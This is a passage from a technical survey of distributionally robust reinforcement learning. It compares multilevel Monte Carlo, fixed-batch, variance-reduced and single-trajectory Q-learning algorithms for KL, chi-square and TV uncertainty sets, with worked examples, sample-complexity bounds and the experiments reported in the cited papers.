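The update centres the set on the single observed state. KL and chi-square sets cannot add next states that their centre lacks, so this set contains only the observation, whatever the radius, and the plug-in estimate is V(s′). The KL dual form gives the same result, because with one sample its objective is V(s′) − ηδ, which is largest at η = 0. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, point out that the resulting target, r + γV(s′), is the one ordinary Q-learning uses. In the running example, with next-state values 10, 4 and 0 and nominal probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and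 0.1, the estimate averages 7.2, whereas the worst case over a KL set of radius 0.1 is 5.52.

### The bias of a larger sample

With a simulator, the learner can request several next states for the same state-action pair and compute the worst case around their observed frequencies. This plug-in estimate reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. For the KL set of radius 0.1, its exact average over all possible samples is 6.41 with two next states and 5.93 with four. When the number of next states n is large, the estimate exceeds the true value by about 1.1/n on average, which is still about 0.01 for n = 100.

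The bias is always upwards, because the worst-case value is a convex function of the nominal distribution, and the average of a convex function over random inputs is at least its value at the average input. In this example, four samples miss the state worth 0 about two times in three. When that happens, the KL set around the sample excludes that state, so the estimate leaves out the worst outcome. A learner with this bias overestimates how robust its policy is.

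Smaller step sizes average out noise but don't remove the bias. If each estimate of the next-state value is too high by up to b, the learned Q-values can be too high by up to γb/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the four-sample bias of 0.40 could grow to 3.6. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) explains that model-free algorithms therefore usually need a number of samples per update that grows polynomially with 1/ε, where ε is the target accuracy.

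### A random level and a weighted correction

Liu and colleagues remove the bias with multilevel Monte Carlo, a technique that Jose Blanchet and Peter Glynn adapted in 2015 to estimate nonlinear functions of expectations. The learner usually computes an estimate from a few samples. Occasionally it draws a much larger sample, measures how much the estimate changes when the sample size doubles, and weights that change heavily because such large samples are rare.

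For one state-action pair, the procedure is as follows. The parameter ψ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

1. Draw a random level N, which equals n with probability ψ(1 − ψ)ⁿ for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. Request 2^(N+1) next states from the simulator.
3. Compute the plug-in estimate three times: from the full sample, from the odd-numbered half and from the even-numbered half.
4. Subtract the average of the two half-sample estimates from the full-sample estimate. Call the difference Δ.
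5. Return V(s′₁) + Δ/(ψ(1 − ψ)ᴺ), where s′₁ is the first next state in the sample.

Each plug-in estimate requires a one-dimensional search over η. The learner then forms the target from the reward and γ times the returned number, moves the table entry part of the way towards it, and discards the sample. It does this for every state-action pair in every round.

Suppose ψ = 0.6, the sampled level is 1, and the four sampled next-state values are 10, 4, 10 and 0. At radius 0.1, the full-sample estimate is 4.08. The odd half (10 and 10) gives 10 and the even half (4 and 0) gives 1.12, for an average of 5.56, so Δ = 4.08 − 5.56 = −1.48. Level 1 has probability 0.24, so the correction is −6.15 and the procedure returns 10 − 6.15 = 3.85. The estimator only has to be correct on average, so a single run can miss the true value of 5.52 by this much.

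To see that it is, let F(n) be the average plug-in estimate from n samples. At level n, the full sample has 2^(n+1) members and each half has 2ⁿ, so Δ averages F(2^(n+1)) − F(2ⁿ). The level occurs with probability ψ(1 − ψ)ⁿ, and the procedure divides by the same probability, so each difference counts exactly once in the overall average:

F(1) + [F(2) − F(1)] + [F(4) − F(2)] + [F(8) − F(4)] + …

Neighbouring terms cancel, leaving the limit of F(n) for large samples, which is the true worst-case value. In the example, the sum starts at 7.20, the first correction subtracts 0.79, the second 0.48, and the later ones together 0.40, for a total of 5.52. Because of convexity, Δ is never positive, so no correction raises the estimate.

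Liu and colleagues also allow the distribution of random rewards to vary within a KL set of the same radius, and they estimate the worst-case reward in the same way. They prove that the algorithm converges to the optimal robust Q-function, but only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. It was the first model-free algorithm for KL sets. They describe it as the first for the problem, but Wang and Zou had published their algorithm for contamination sets the year before.

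### Why the level parameter has to lie between one half and three quarters

Level n needs 2^(n+1) samples and occurs with probability ψ(1 − ψ)ⁿ. From one level to the next, the cost doubles and the probability shrinks by the factor 1 − ψ. The expected number of next states is therefore finite only if 2(1 − ψ) is below 1, which means that ψ must exceed one half. It is then

2ψ/(2ψ − 1)

This is 6 samples at ψ = 0.6 and 51 at ψ = 0.51. Liu and colleagues require ψ to be below one half, so their algorithm needs an infinite number of samples per update in expectation. Each update still uses a finite number of samples, but occasional huge draws dominate the running average of samples per update.

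They had a reason to keep ψ low, because a high ψ makes the high levels rare. The procedure then divides their corrections by very small probabilities, which may make the variance infinite. Level n contributes the average of Δ² divided by ψ(1 − ψ)ⁿ. If the average of Δ² only halves with each level, these contributions have a finite sum only when ψ is below one half, and no value of ψ makes both the cost and the variance finite. If the average shrinks to a quarter with each level, the sum is finite for any ψ below three quarters.

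How fast Δ shrinks depends on how smooth the worst-case value is as a function of the nominal distribution. The frequencies in the full sample are the average of the frequencies in its halves, so Δ would be zero if the function were linear. If the function is smooth, its linear part cancels and Δ is proportional to the squared difference between the halves. Frequencies in m samples are typically off by about 1/√m, so Δ is of order 1/m, and Δ² falls to a quarter whenever m doubles.

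The cancellation fails at a kink. Suppose there are two next states, worth 1 and 0, and the better one has probability p. The worst case over a TV set of radius σ is p − σ, or 0 if σ is larger than p. When p equals σ, one half-sample often falls on the sloping side of the kink and the other on the flat side. Δ is then of order 1/√m, so its square only halves at each level.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, prove that for KL sets the average of Δ² falls to a quarter if the radius is small enough. This allows any ψ between one half and three quarters. They draw separate random levels for the reward and the next state, so they need 4ψ/(2ψ − 1) samples per state-action pair on average. Their bound on the total number of samples is proportional to this average times a variance term, and the product is smallest at ψ ≈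 0.646. They use ψ = 5/8, which takes 10 samples per pair on average and gives a product about 3% above the minimum.

### The first finite bound and its limit on the radius

The radius must satisfy 1 − e^(−δ) ≤ p_min/2, where p_min is the smallest non-zero probability of any next state or reward in the nominal model. This condition keeps the nominal probabilities away from a point where the KL value loses its smoothness. In the two-state example, that point is p = 1 − e^(−δ). At or below it, nature can eliminate the better state entirely, so the worst-case value is 0. The condition ensures that every non-zero probability is at least twice this threshold.

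This condition severely restricts the radius δ. With p_min = 0.1, as in the running example, δ can be at most 0.051, which lowers the expected next-state value from 7.2 to about 6.0. With p_min = 0.01, δ can be at most about 0.005, which lowers the mean by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Wang, Si and colleagues consider the condition technical and conjecture that the same bound holds without it. Their proof already extends to all but finitely many radii for a given model, although the constants then depend on how close the radius is to an exception.

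Under the condition, the expected number of samples that suffices for a root-mean-square error of ε in the worst table entry is, ignoring constants and logarithms,

SA/((1 − γ)⁵ ε² p_min⁶ δ⁴)

According to Wang, Si and colleagues, this was the first guarantee for a model-free algorithm on this problem with a finite expected number of samples. The last two factors come from their bound on the variance of the estimate. One part of that bound measures how sharply the KL value curves and contributes 1/(p_min² δ⁴). The other part is the fourth power of the sampling error in each frequency relative to its probability, and contributes 1/p_min⁴.

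The factor 1/δ⁴ cannot be inherent to the problem. As δ approaches zero, the robust Q-function approaches the ordinary one, and learning it should become no harder than ordinary Q-learning. Wang, Si and colleagues make this point, and say that every part of the bound except the factor SA can probably be improved. They also note that the theorem's step sizes depend on p_min, which the learner typically doesn't know.

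### Experiments on a hard decision process and an inventory

They first tested the algorithm on a decision process with four states and two actions, which Gen Li and colleagues had designed to be difficult for ordinary Q-learning. They used a KL radius of 0.1 and averaged the largest error in the table over 200 runs of 5,000 rounds, at discount factors of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With step sizes of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k) in round k, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√k, as the theorem predicts. With a constant step size of 0.008, it fell geometrically and then levelled off, also as predicted.

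In a second test on the same process, Wang, Si and colleagues ran the algorithm at ten values of the discount factor γ between 0.7 and 0.95 and fitted a line to the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of 1 − γ. The slopes after 500, 1,000 and 1,500 rounds were −2.031, −2.007 and −2.021. A slope of −2 means that the error is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², which corresponds to a sample requirement proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁴, whereas the theorem gives the fifth power. The extra power may come from the proof, because the same general method gives a fifth power for ordinary Q-learning, whose true rate is the fourth. Wang, Si and colleagues caution, however, that their estimate may behave worse than the single-sample target of ordinary Q-learning, because it has no upper limit on the number of samples it uses.

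In a third test they varied δ. The speed of convergence hardly changed as δ became small, which supports their view that the factor 1/δ⁴ is an artefact. The speed also became insensitive to δ when δ was large.

The last experiment compared the two ranges of ψ on an inventory problem that Liu and colleagues also used. A shop holds up to seven items, orders new stock each day and faces demand uniformly distributed between 0 and 7. Placing an order costs 3, holding an item costs 1 and each lost sale costs 2. The discount factor was 0.7 and the radius 0.5. Wang, Si and colleagues ran 300 trajectories of 5,000 rounds with ψ = 5/8 and another 300 with ψ = 0.499, just inside the range of Liu and colleagues.

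The version with ψ = 5/8 needed fewer samples at every error level, and its results varied much less. With ψ = 0.499, the error also fell at roughly the usual rate, but the plot of error against sample count had long horizontal jumps where a single draw used many samples without improving the table much. A rough calculation gives the size of the largest jumps. The problem has 36 permissible state-action pairs, so one run makes 180,000 next-state estimates. The highest level among them is likely to be about 17 at ψ = 0.499, which takes 262,144 samples for one estimate, and about 12 at ψ = 5/8, which takes 8,192.

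None of these tests satisfies the condition on the radius. In the inventory problem, the smallest transition probability is 1/8, which allows a radius of at most 0.065, but the test used 0.5. In the four-state process, one transition has probability (4γ − 1)/(3γ), so some other transition has probability at most (1 − γ)/(3γ). The radius can therefore be at most 0.074 at γ = 0.7 and 0.019 at γ = 0.9, but the tests used 0.1. The algorithm still converged, which is some evidence for the conjecture that the condition is unnecessary, but two small problems are not enough to establish it.

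### Capping the level

Wang, Zou and Wang (2024) object that the radius often has to be large, particularly when the simulator is a poor copy of the real system. Their threshold algorithm removes the condition on the radius and covers TV and chi-square sets as well as KL sets. It fixes ψ at one half and sets a maximum level N_max. If the random level exceeds N_max, the learner draws a single next state and uses V(s′) without a correction. Otherwise it proceeds as before, except that it draws one extra next state for the starting term.

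With the cap, the telescoping sum stops early. The terms up to N_max sum to the average plug-in estimate from 2^(N_max+1) samples, so the multilevel estimate has exactly the same bias as a plug-in estimate from that many samples, but it needs far fewer samples on average. At ψ = ½, each level up to the cap adds one sample to the expected number, because the sample size doubles from one level to the next while the probability halves. The expected number of next states is therefore N_max + 2. With a maximum level of 9, the estimate has the same bias as a plug-in estimate from 1,024 samples but uses an average of 11.

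The drawback is a noisier estimate. If the average of Δ² only halves from one level to the next, as it may at a kink, every level adds about the same amount of variance. Wang, Zou and Wang show that the variance grows at most in proportion to N_max, up to logarithms, while the bias is at most of order N_max × 2^(−N_max/2). Setting ψ = ½ thus keeps the growth of both the expected number of samples and the variance linear in N_max, up to logarithms. Because this requires no smoothness assumption, they can include TV sets.

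They set N_max to twice the binary logarithm of the number of rounds T, and use the step size 2 log T/((1 − γ)T) throughout. Up to logarithms, the number of samples that suffices for a root-mean-square error of ε is then

- SA/((1 − γ)⁵ ε²) for TV and chi-square sets
- SA/((1 − γ)⁵ ε² p_min²) for KL sets

According to Wang, Zou and Wang, the TV and chi-square bounds were the first finite bounds for a model-free algorithm. An algorithm that resamples the next state has since given a sharper bound for TV. None of the three bounds limits the radius. For KL sets, the theorem defines the cap as the larger of two expressions. One contains p_min, but the other is larger for any realistic number of states, so the learner doesn't need to know p_min to run the algorithm.

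The cap is higher than it needs to be. For a million rounds it is about 40, and the chance that a given state-action pair ever exceeds it during the run is about one in a million. The run therefore behaves almost exactly like the uncapped algorithm with ψ = ½, and the largest draw for each pair will probably contain about two million samples. A cap of about log₂ T, half as high, would limit the largest draw to about 2T samples and still keep the squared bias at about the level of the remaining error in the theorem, up to logarithmic factors.

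The published TV version also needs fixing. The telescoping sum works only if it starts from the one-sample plug-in estimate, which the first correction then cancels. That estimate is V(s′) for KL and chi-square sets, but for a TV set it is the contamination value, (1 − σ)V(s′) + σ min V. The formula in the paper starts from V(s′) for all three sets. In the running example, with a TV radius of 0.2, the average would then approach 7.20 + (5.20 − 5.76) = 6.64 as the cap rises, instead of 5.20. Starting from the contamination value fixes this. Taking the minimum in the TV dual form only over the next states in the sample also fixes it, but nature could then no longer send the process to states that the nominal kernel never reaches.

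*Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) uses a related estimator for problems where the agent maximises its long-run average reward. Without discounting, the robust Bellman operator has no factor γ to shrink errors. For KL and chi-square sets, the paper writes the worst-case value as a function of a few moments of the next-state values under the nominal kernel, and estimates it with a limited number of levels. The target accuracy determines this number and the size of the smallest sample.

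### Why KL sets depend on the rarest transition

Unlike the TV and chi-square bounds, the KL bound contains p_min, because nature can magnify the probability of rare outcomes far more within a KL set. For example, if a disastrous next state has a nominal probability of one in a million, nature can raise it to about 1.2% within a KL radius of 0.1, a factor of roughly 12,000, but only to about 0.03% within a chi-square radius of 0.1.

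A learner with n samples may miss a state whose nominal probability is below 1/n. For a chi-square set of radius ρ, missing the state changes the value by at most about √(ρ/n) times the range of values, which shrinks as fast as ordinary sampling noise. For a KL set of radius δ, the error is about δ/log n times the range, which falls so slowly that the learner has to observe the state to get the value right. A TV set gives the state even more weight, but the learner doesn't have to observe it, because the TV dual form uses the lowest value in the table directly.

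Similarly, Wang, Si and colleagues point out that with KL sets, a learner must in the worst case know every possible next state and reward, which takes at least 1/p_min samples. Li and colleagues found the same requirement for a model-based method. Their guarantee for KL sets applies once the number of samples for each state-action pair is at least 12/p_min times a logarithmic factor.

### Fixed batches and variance reduction

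In *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* (2024), Wang, Si and colleagues dropped the random levels. In each round, their algorithm draws a batch of fixed size for every state-action pair and computes one plug-in estimate from it, without correcting the bias. They describe the algorithm as easier to implement than the multilevel version.

The batch has to be large enough to make the bias harmless. If every pair had the bias of the running example, about 1.1/n, the final error at γ = 0.9 would be about 10/n, so an accuracy of 0.1 would require batches of about 100. The multilevel estimate uses only 10 samples on average, but larger batches also reduce the noise, so the learner needs fewer rounds. A batch of 100 has about a hundredth of the variance of a single sample, so the total number of samples need not rise for the same accuracy. The multilevel method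 has the advantage only when the learner must update the table after every few samples.

The batch algorithm has a bound of SA/((1 − γ)⁵ ε² p_min³). This has three fewer powers of 1/p_min than the 2023 bound and does not depend on δ. Earlier analyses of model-based methods also had a factor of 1/δ², so they too suggested that learning becomes harder as the robust problem approaches the ordinary one. The 2024 paper gives the first bounds for KL sets that stay finite as δ goes to zero. It still limits nature's power through a condition on the radius similar to the one in the 2023 paper.

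The second algorithm in the paper improves the dependence on the discount factor with variance reduction, a technique that Martin Wainwright had applied to ordinary Q-learning. The learner works in stages. At the start of each stage it freezes a copy of the Q-table and uses a very large batch to estimate the robust Bellman update of this copy accurately. During the stage it draws small batches, and from each one it estimates two updates, one for the current table and one for the frozen copy. The target is

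accurate update of the copy + (small-batch update of the current table − small-batch update of the copy)

Both updates in the bracket use the same samples. While the two tables are close, an unlucky sample shifts both updates by nearly the same amount, so their difference contains little noise. Each stage ends with a better table, which becomes the next frozen copy. The learner must store a second table and the accurate update, but memory still grows only as SA.

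The bound for this version is SA/((1 − γ)⁴ ε² p_min³), which is better by one factor of 1/(1 − γ). The paper's abstract omits p_min³, which can make the bound look better than it is.

### The bounds side by side

The following table omits the common factor SA/ε², constants and logarithms. The last column evaluates the remaining factors at γ = 0.9, p_min = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, a radius small enough to satisfy the 2023 condition.

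| Algorithm | Set | Remaining factor | Limit on the radius | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilevel, ψ between ½ and ¾ | KL | 1/((1 − γ)⁵ p_min⁶ δ⁴) | yes | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Fixed batches | KL | 1/((1 − γ)⁵ p_min³) | yes | 8 × 10⁸ |
| Variance-reduced | KL | 1/((1 − γ)⁴ p_min³) | yes | 8 × 10⁷ |
| Capped multilevel | KL | 1/((1 − γ)⁵ p_min²) | no | 4 × 10⁷ |
| Capped multilevel | TV, chi-square | 1/(1 − γ)⁵ | no | 10⁵ |

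These numbers are upper bounds with unknown constants, so they are more reliable for comparing the proofs than for comparing the algorithms. For example, the enormous value in the first row comes mostly from factors that the experiments did not reflect. The capped algorithm differs mainly in its choice of ψ, but its bound is a trillion times smaller at these settings.

Of the two best KL bounds, the variance-reduced one is lower when p_min is larger than 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.05, for example, it is one fifth of the capped algorithm's bound. Wang, Zou and Wang expect that variance reduction would also remove one power of 1/(1 − γ) from their own algorithm's bound, but they leave this to future work.

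Model-based methods still have better guarantees. Li and colleagues show that SA/((1 − γ)⁴ ε² p_min) samples from a simulator are enough for KL sets of any radius, and their proof covers the more general s-rectangular sets. At the settings in the table, the factor for their method is 2 × 10⁵, about 1/200 of the best model-free value. The model-free algorithms in the table save memory by not storing a kernel, but they still need a simulator.

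## Divergence sets from a single trajectory: learning the dual variable alongside the values

The multilevel estimator needs many next states from the same state-action pair at once. A simulator can supply them, but a single trajectory yields only one next state per step, and the following step is usually at a different pair. If a trajectory visits 1,000 pairs equally often, it needs about 8,000 steps to collect eight next states for one of them, and about eight million to collect the 8,192 that an occasional high level requires. The learner could save its observations until it had enough, but it would have to store a growing record of transitions for every pair, which model-free methods are meant to avoid.

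*Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRQ, an algorithm that replaces the large samples with running averages that the learner updates at each visit.

### A dual variable for every state-action pair

The simulator methods for KL sets search for the best dual variable (the number optimized in the dual form) from scratch with each batch of samples. DRQ instead stores a dual variable for each state-action pair and adjusts it slightly at each visit. Once the Q-values settle, the best dual variable hardly changes between visits, so the small adjustments gradually bring the stored one close to it.

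DRQ covers the Cressie-Read family, a range of divergences indexed by a number k. For a set of radius ρ, the worst-case next-state value is

max over τ of { τ − c E[((τ − v)₊)^k\*]^(1/k\*) }, where k\* = k/(k − 1) and c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k)

At k = 2 this is the chi-square dual form, except that the Cressie-Read divergence has an extra factor of ½, so a radius of ρ corresponds to a chi-square radius of 2ρ. The KL divergence is the limit as k approaches 1. The algorithm can only approximate this limit, because the exponent k\* is 11 at k = 1.1 and becomes infinite at k = 1. Liang and colleagues note that a larger k gives a smaller set at the same radius. In the running example (next-state values 10, 4 and 0 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), a radius of 0.1 gives a worst-case value of 5.52 for KL and 5.59 for k = 2.

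The chi-square case shows how the algorithm works. With ρ now standing for the ordinary chi-square radius, define two averages under the nominal kernel:

Z₁ = E[((τ − v)₊)²] and Z₂ = E[(τ − v)₊]

The quantity to maximise is τ − √((1 + ρ)Z₁), and its slope in τ is 1 − √(1 + ρ) Z₂/√Z₁. In the running example with ρ = 0.2, the slope is zero at τ = 15.25, where Z₁ is 77.8, Z₂ is 8.05 and the maximum is 5.59.

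A learner that computed this slope from one observation at a time would get it wrong because of the square root. With a single observed value below τ, the ratio Z₂/√Z₁ is 1, so the slope is 1 − √1.2 = −0.095 however far τ lies above the observation. If the value is above τ, the slope is 1. Averaged over the three next states, the slope is positive for τ below 10 and negative above it, so τ would settle at 10. One-sample targets computed with this τ would average 6.93 instead of 5.59.

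Z₁ and Z₂, however, are plain averages, so one observation gives an unbiased estimate of each as long as τ and the Q-table stay fixed. DRQ therefore tracks Z₁ and Z₂ and computes the root and the ratio from the tracked values.

### Three step sizes

At each step of the trajectory, the chi-square version of DRQ

1. takes the action with the highest Q-value, or occasionally a random one, and observes the reward r and next state s′;
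2. moves Z₁ and Z₂ for the current pair towards ((τ − V(s′))₊)² and (τ − V(s′))₊, with step size ζ₁;
3. adds ζ₂ (1 − √(1 + ρ) Z₂/√Z₁) to τ;
4. moves Q(s,a) towards r + γ(τ − √((1 + ρ)Z₁)), with step size ζ₃.

The learner stores four numbers per pair, so memory still grows as SA.

The three step sizes must shrink at different rates. Liang and colleagues suggest 1/(1 + n^0.6) for the averages, 1/(1 + n^0.8) for τ and 1/(1 + n) for the Q-table, where n counts the steps. After a million steps these are about 1/4,000, 1/63,000 and 1/1,000,000, and the gaps keep widening. (The formal condition in the paper has the order reversed, but its explanation and examples agree with the order given here.)

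The averages Z₁ and Z₂ have to move fastest because their correct values depend on the current τ and the current table. If τ moved as quickly, the averages would mix observations from many values of τ, and the slope would be wrong. When τ moves much more slowly, it is almost constant over the period that the averages cover, so they can get close to their correct values. For the same reason, the Q-table has to change much more slowly than τ. This keeps τ close to its best value for the current table, and the target in step 4 then approaches the robust Bellman update.

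These requirements apply only in the long run. In their main tabular experiment, Liang and colleagues multiply the powers of n by different constants, and with these settings the averages have a smaller step size than τ does for the first 100,000 of three million steps.

If the averages are exact, a poor value of τ can only make the estimate too pessimistic, because the worst-case value is a maximum over τ. At τ = 10, for instance, the estimate in the running example would be 5.00, which is too low but still a valid lower bound on the worst case. Errors in the averages can make the estimate either too low or too high.

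### What the convergence theorem covers

Liang and colleagues prove that the averages, the dual variables and the Q-table all converge to their correct values with probability 1. The guarantee is asymptotic and gives no convergence rate, so it does not establish how many steps suffice for a given accuracy.

The proof covers a modified algorithm that clips τ and the Q-values to bounded ranges and updates every entry of the table at every step. For the single trajectory, where only one entry changes at a time, the paper refers to the method John Tsitsiklis used for ordinary Q-learning in 1994 but does not work out the details.

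The proof also assumes that the updates are Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the stored numbers changes an update at most proportionally. The ratio Z₂/√Z₁ breaks this assumption near Z₁ = 0. If an action always leads to the same next state, the best τ equals that state's value and Z₁ tends to 0. The theorem is therefore less secure for problems with deterministic transitions, at least without a small constant added under the square root.

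### DRQ on a windy cliff and a put option

In the main tabular experiment, a robot crosses a small grid beside water. Wind moves it in a random direction with probability p. The reward is 5 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the water. Liang and colleagues trained policies at p = 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.9 for three million steps per run, and tested them at p from 0.5 to 0.9.

The robust policies moved away from the water before heading for the goal, so they took longer to arrive. A radius of 1.0, in the paper's units, gave the best results for p between 0.6 and 0.8, and 1.5 was better at p = 0.9. The robust policies also beat ordinary Q-learning at p = 0.5, the training condition. No policy can beat the true nominal optimum there in expected discounted reward, so either ordinary Q-learning had not converged or the test measured something slightly different, such as undiscounted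 reward.

Liang and colleagues also ran Wang and Zou's contamination algorithm with the best R between 0.1 and 0.9. It mostly performed like ordinary Q-learning, but did worse at p = 0.8 and 0.9. They attribute this to the contamination set being too conservative. Another explanation is that a contamination-robust policy is essentially an ordinary policy with a shorter horizon, with no special protection against stronger wind.

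The second test used an American put option, a contract that lets its holder sell an asset at a fixed price, here 100, at any of several stages. The asset's price rises or falls by 2% at each of five stages, and the learner decides when to sell. The problem has 602 states and a discount factor of 0.95. Ordinary Q-learning earned the most when the price rose with probability 0.3 to 0.5. DRQ did significantly better at 0.6 and 0.7, where rising prices make the option less valuable.

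The option problem also gave the clearest comparison of sample requirements:

| Method | Samples to converge |
| --- | --- |
| Model-based | fewer than 10⁴ |
| DRQ | 10⁵ |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo (Liu and colleagues) | 10⁷ |

The model-based method draws the same number of samples at every state-action pair, so 10⁴ samples amount to about eight per pair. The hundredfold gap between DRQ and the multilevel method is partly due to a poor choice of the level parameter ψ. Liang and colleagues set ψ to ½, which makes the expected number of next states per update infinite. Setting it to 5/8 would require five next states per update on average, but they didn't test that value.

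### The deep version

For larger problems, Liang and colleagues built on DQN, which replaces the Q-table with a neural network and trains it on stored transitions. A second network predicts the dual variable for each state and action, and learns ten times as fast as the Q-network. They used k = 2 with a radius of 0.3, which is a chi-square radius of 0.6. They trained for 10⁸ steps on CartPole and 3 × 10⁷ on LunarLander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft.

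They then disturbed the tasks by replacing some actions with random ones, weakening the spacecraft's engines or changing the force that moves the cart. In the paper's plots, ordinary DQN deteriorates under slight disturbances. The deep version of DRQ held up about as well as two earlier robust methods, although one of these, RFQI, did poorly on LunarLander. Liang and colleagues suggest that RFQI's restriction to total variation sets may be the cause. The comparison used the same radius for both methods, but the same radius gives different amounts of protection with different sets.

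This version drops the running averages, so only two speeds remain. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the learned dual variable may not be the best one, but argue that this would only lower the targets and make the policy more cautious. That is true if the expectation inside the root is exact. If the learner takes the root separately for each transition, the targets can be too high. In the running example, one-sample targets average 6.93 instead of 5.59. The pseudocode doesn't show which case applies, because its target omits both the root and the separate dual-variable term. The experiments therefore support the deep algorithm as a practical method, but they don't show that it learns the chi-square robust values.

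### A price on divergence instead of a limit

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation*, avoid the square root by changing the robust problem. In their version, nature may choose any next-state distribution q but pays a price λ for each unit of divergence from the nominal distribution P. With the chi-square divergence, the worst-case next-state value becomes

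min over q of { Σ q(s′)v(s′) + λ χ²(q‖P) } = max over τ of { τ − λ − E[((τ − v)₊)²]/(4λ) }

Increasing λ keeps nature closer to P and so reduces robustness. The Bellman operator with this penalised value is still a contraction with factor γ, and its fixed point is the optimal penalised value.

The formula on the right contains one expectation and applies no root to it, so for a fixed τ, a single observation gives unbiased estimates of the whole expression and its slope. The learner therefore no longer needs Z₁ and Z₂. For one next state, the slope is 1 − (τ − v)₊/(2λ). In the running example with λ = 4.02, the best τ is again 15.25. At that τ, the three possible observations give slopes of about 0.35, −0.40 and −0.89, whose weighted average is zero.

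A set with a fixed radius ρ has a similar formula, but λ is then a second dual variable, which the learner must also find:

max over λ ≥ 0 and τ of { τ − λ(1 + ρ) − E[((τ − v)₊)²]/(4λ) }

This formula is also free of roots, but its slope in λ contains the expectation divided by 4λ², which has no upper limit as λ approaches zero. If τ exceeds the observed value by 1 and λ is 0.01, that term is 2,500. The learner can't just keep λ away from zero, because the best λ is zero when the next state is certain. Standard guarantees for stochastic gradient methods require bounded slopes, so they don't apply. Solving for the best λ algebraically removes this problem but brings back the square root, which gives the formula that DRQ uses. Yang and colleagues fix λ in advance, which keeps the slopes bounded as long as τ stays within a finite range.

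### Matching a penalty to a radius

At a single state-action pair, every penalty corresponds to a radius. As long as no probability reaches zero, a chi-square penalty λ produces the same worst distribution as a radius equal to the variance of the next-state values divided by 4λ². In the running example the variance is 12.96, so λ = 4.02 corresponds to a radius of 0.2. The expected next-state value under the worst distribution is 5.59 in both cases, but the penalised value also includes λ times the divergence, which is 0.80, and comes to 6.40. For any q, the expected next-state value is at least 6.40 minus 4.02 times the divergence of q from P, so the guarantee weakens as q moves further from P.

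Across a decision process, the same penalty corresponds to different radii at different pairs. If the standard deviation at another pair is half as large, λ = 4.02 gives it a radius of 0.05. A fixed radius subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, while a fixed penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance, so the penalty lowers the value of widely spread outcomes relatively more.

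Yang and colleagues prove that, for a given initial distribution over states, every radius has a penalty that gives the same optimal value, and every penalty has such a radius. As the radius grows from zero, the optimal value falls continuously from the nominal optimum to the value when the worst reachable next state always occurs. Lowering the penalty from infinity to zero covers the same range, so every value in between can be reached with either a radius or a penalty. The theorem equates only the average value over the initial distribution, although the paper introduces it by describing the value functions as exactly the same.

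The policies may still differ. Suppose two actions give the same immediate reward, and nothing uncertain happens after the next state. A risky action leads to the three next states of the running example, and a steadier one leads with equal probability to states worth 8.1 and 4.5. At a chi-square radius of 0.2, the risky action has a worst-case value of 5.59 and the steadier one 5.50, so the robust policy takes the risky action. The penalty that gives the same optimal value is about 1.14. Under it, the risky action is worth 4.45 and the steadier one 5.59, so the policy takes the steadier action.

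### The rate on a single trajectory

On a single trajectory, Yang and colleagues update the Q-value and the dual variable of the current pair at every step. The dual variable's step size shrinks as t^(−2/3) and the Q-table's as 1/t, so the dual variable again moves faster. Their analysis requires the penalised objective to curve downwards around its maximum, so that the updates correct an error in τ at a speed proportional to its size. They show that this holds for the chi-square divergence.

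Unlike the theorem for DRQ, theirs gives a rate. For the chi-square divergence with λ = 1/(1 − γ), and ignoring constants and logarithms, the expected error in the worst table entry after t steps is at most

K/(μ_min³ (1 − γ)³ t^(1/3))

where μ_min is the minimum occupancy, and K is the larger of 1/(1 − γ)² and a term that grows as the trajectory mixes more slowly. Solving for t gives the number of steps that suffices for an error of ε:

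K³/(μ_min⁹ (1 − γ)⁹ ε³)

This grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. With 1,000 pairs that the trajectory visits equally often, a discount factor of 0.9 and a target error of 0.1, it comes to at least 10⁴⁵ steps, compared with 10¹⁰ under the bound for contamination sets. Doubling the number of pairs multiplies the requirement by 512, compared with 2 for contamination sets.

The exponent of t comes from the error in the dual variable τ. Near the maximum, the objective falls in proportion to the squared error in τ, and Yang and colleagues bound the expected squared error by a multiple of t^(−1/3). The algorithm may well do better, since the squared error in this kind of recursion is typically about as large as the step size, which here is t^(−2/3). Yang and colleagues expect that averaging the iterates could improve the rate to t^(−1/2), but leave this to later work.

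Yang and colleagues also analyse a simulator version that freezes the Q-table, takes many gradient steps on every dual variable and then updates the table once. Its sample requirement grows as 1/ε⁴, worse than the 1/ε³ for the single trajectory, because the simulator analysis does not use the curvature condition. They say the simulator version would reach the same rate with this condition.

Their experiments used a chain of ten states with two actions, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay. Every state but the last gives a reward of 1. For the single-trajectory test, they linked the last state back to the start, since otherwise the trajectory would get stuck there and μ_min would be zero. They ran four million steps with 100 random seeds for each setting.

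The table converged well for large penalties but poorly at λ = 0.5, which Yang and colleagues attribute to numerical problems with the step sizes. Convergence was best when the behaviour policy chose both actions about equally often, and worsened as the probability of one action approached zero. With 20 state-action pairs, μ_min is at most 1/20, so at λ = 10 the theorem would require at least 5 × 10²⁶ steps for an error of 1, ignoring constant factors. The experiment suggests that this bound is far too loose, at least for small problems with a mild penalty.

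### Small KL radii: the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation

Another way to simplify the problem is to replace the KL worst case with an approximation that needs no dual variable. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) does this for small radii. As δ approaches zero,

worst-case next-state value = mean − √(2δ) × standard deviation + an error of order δ

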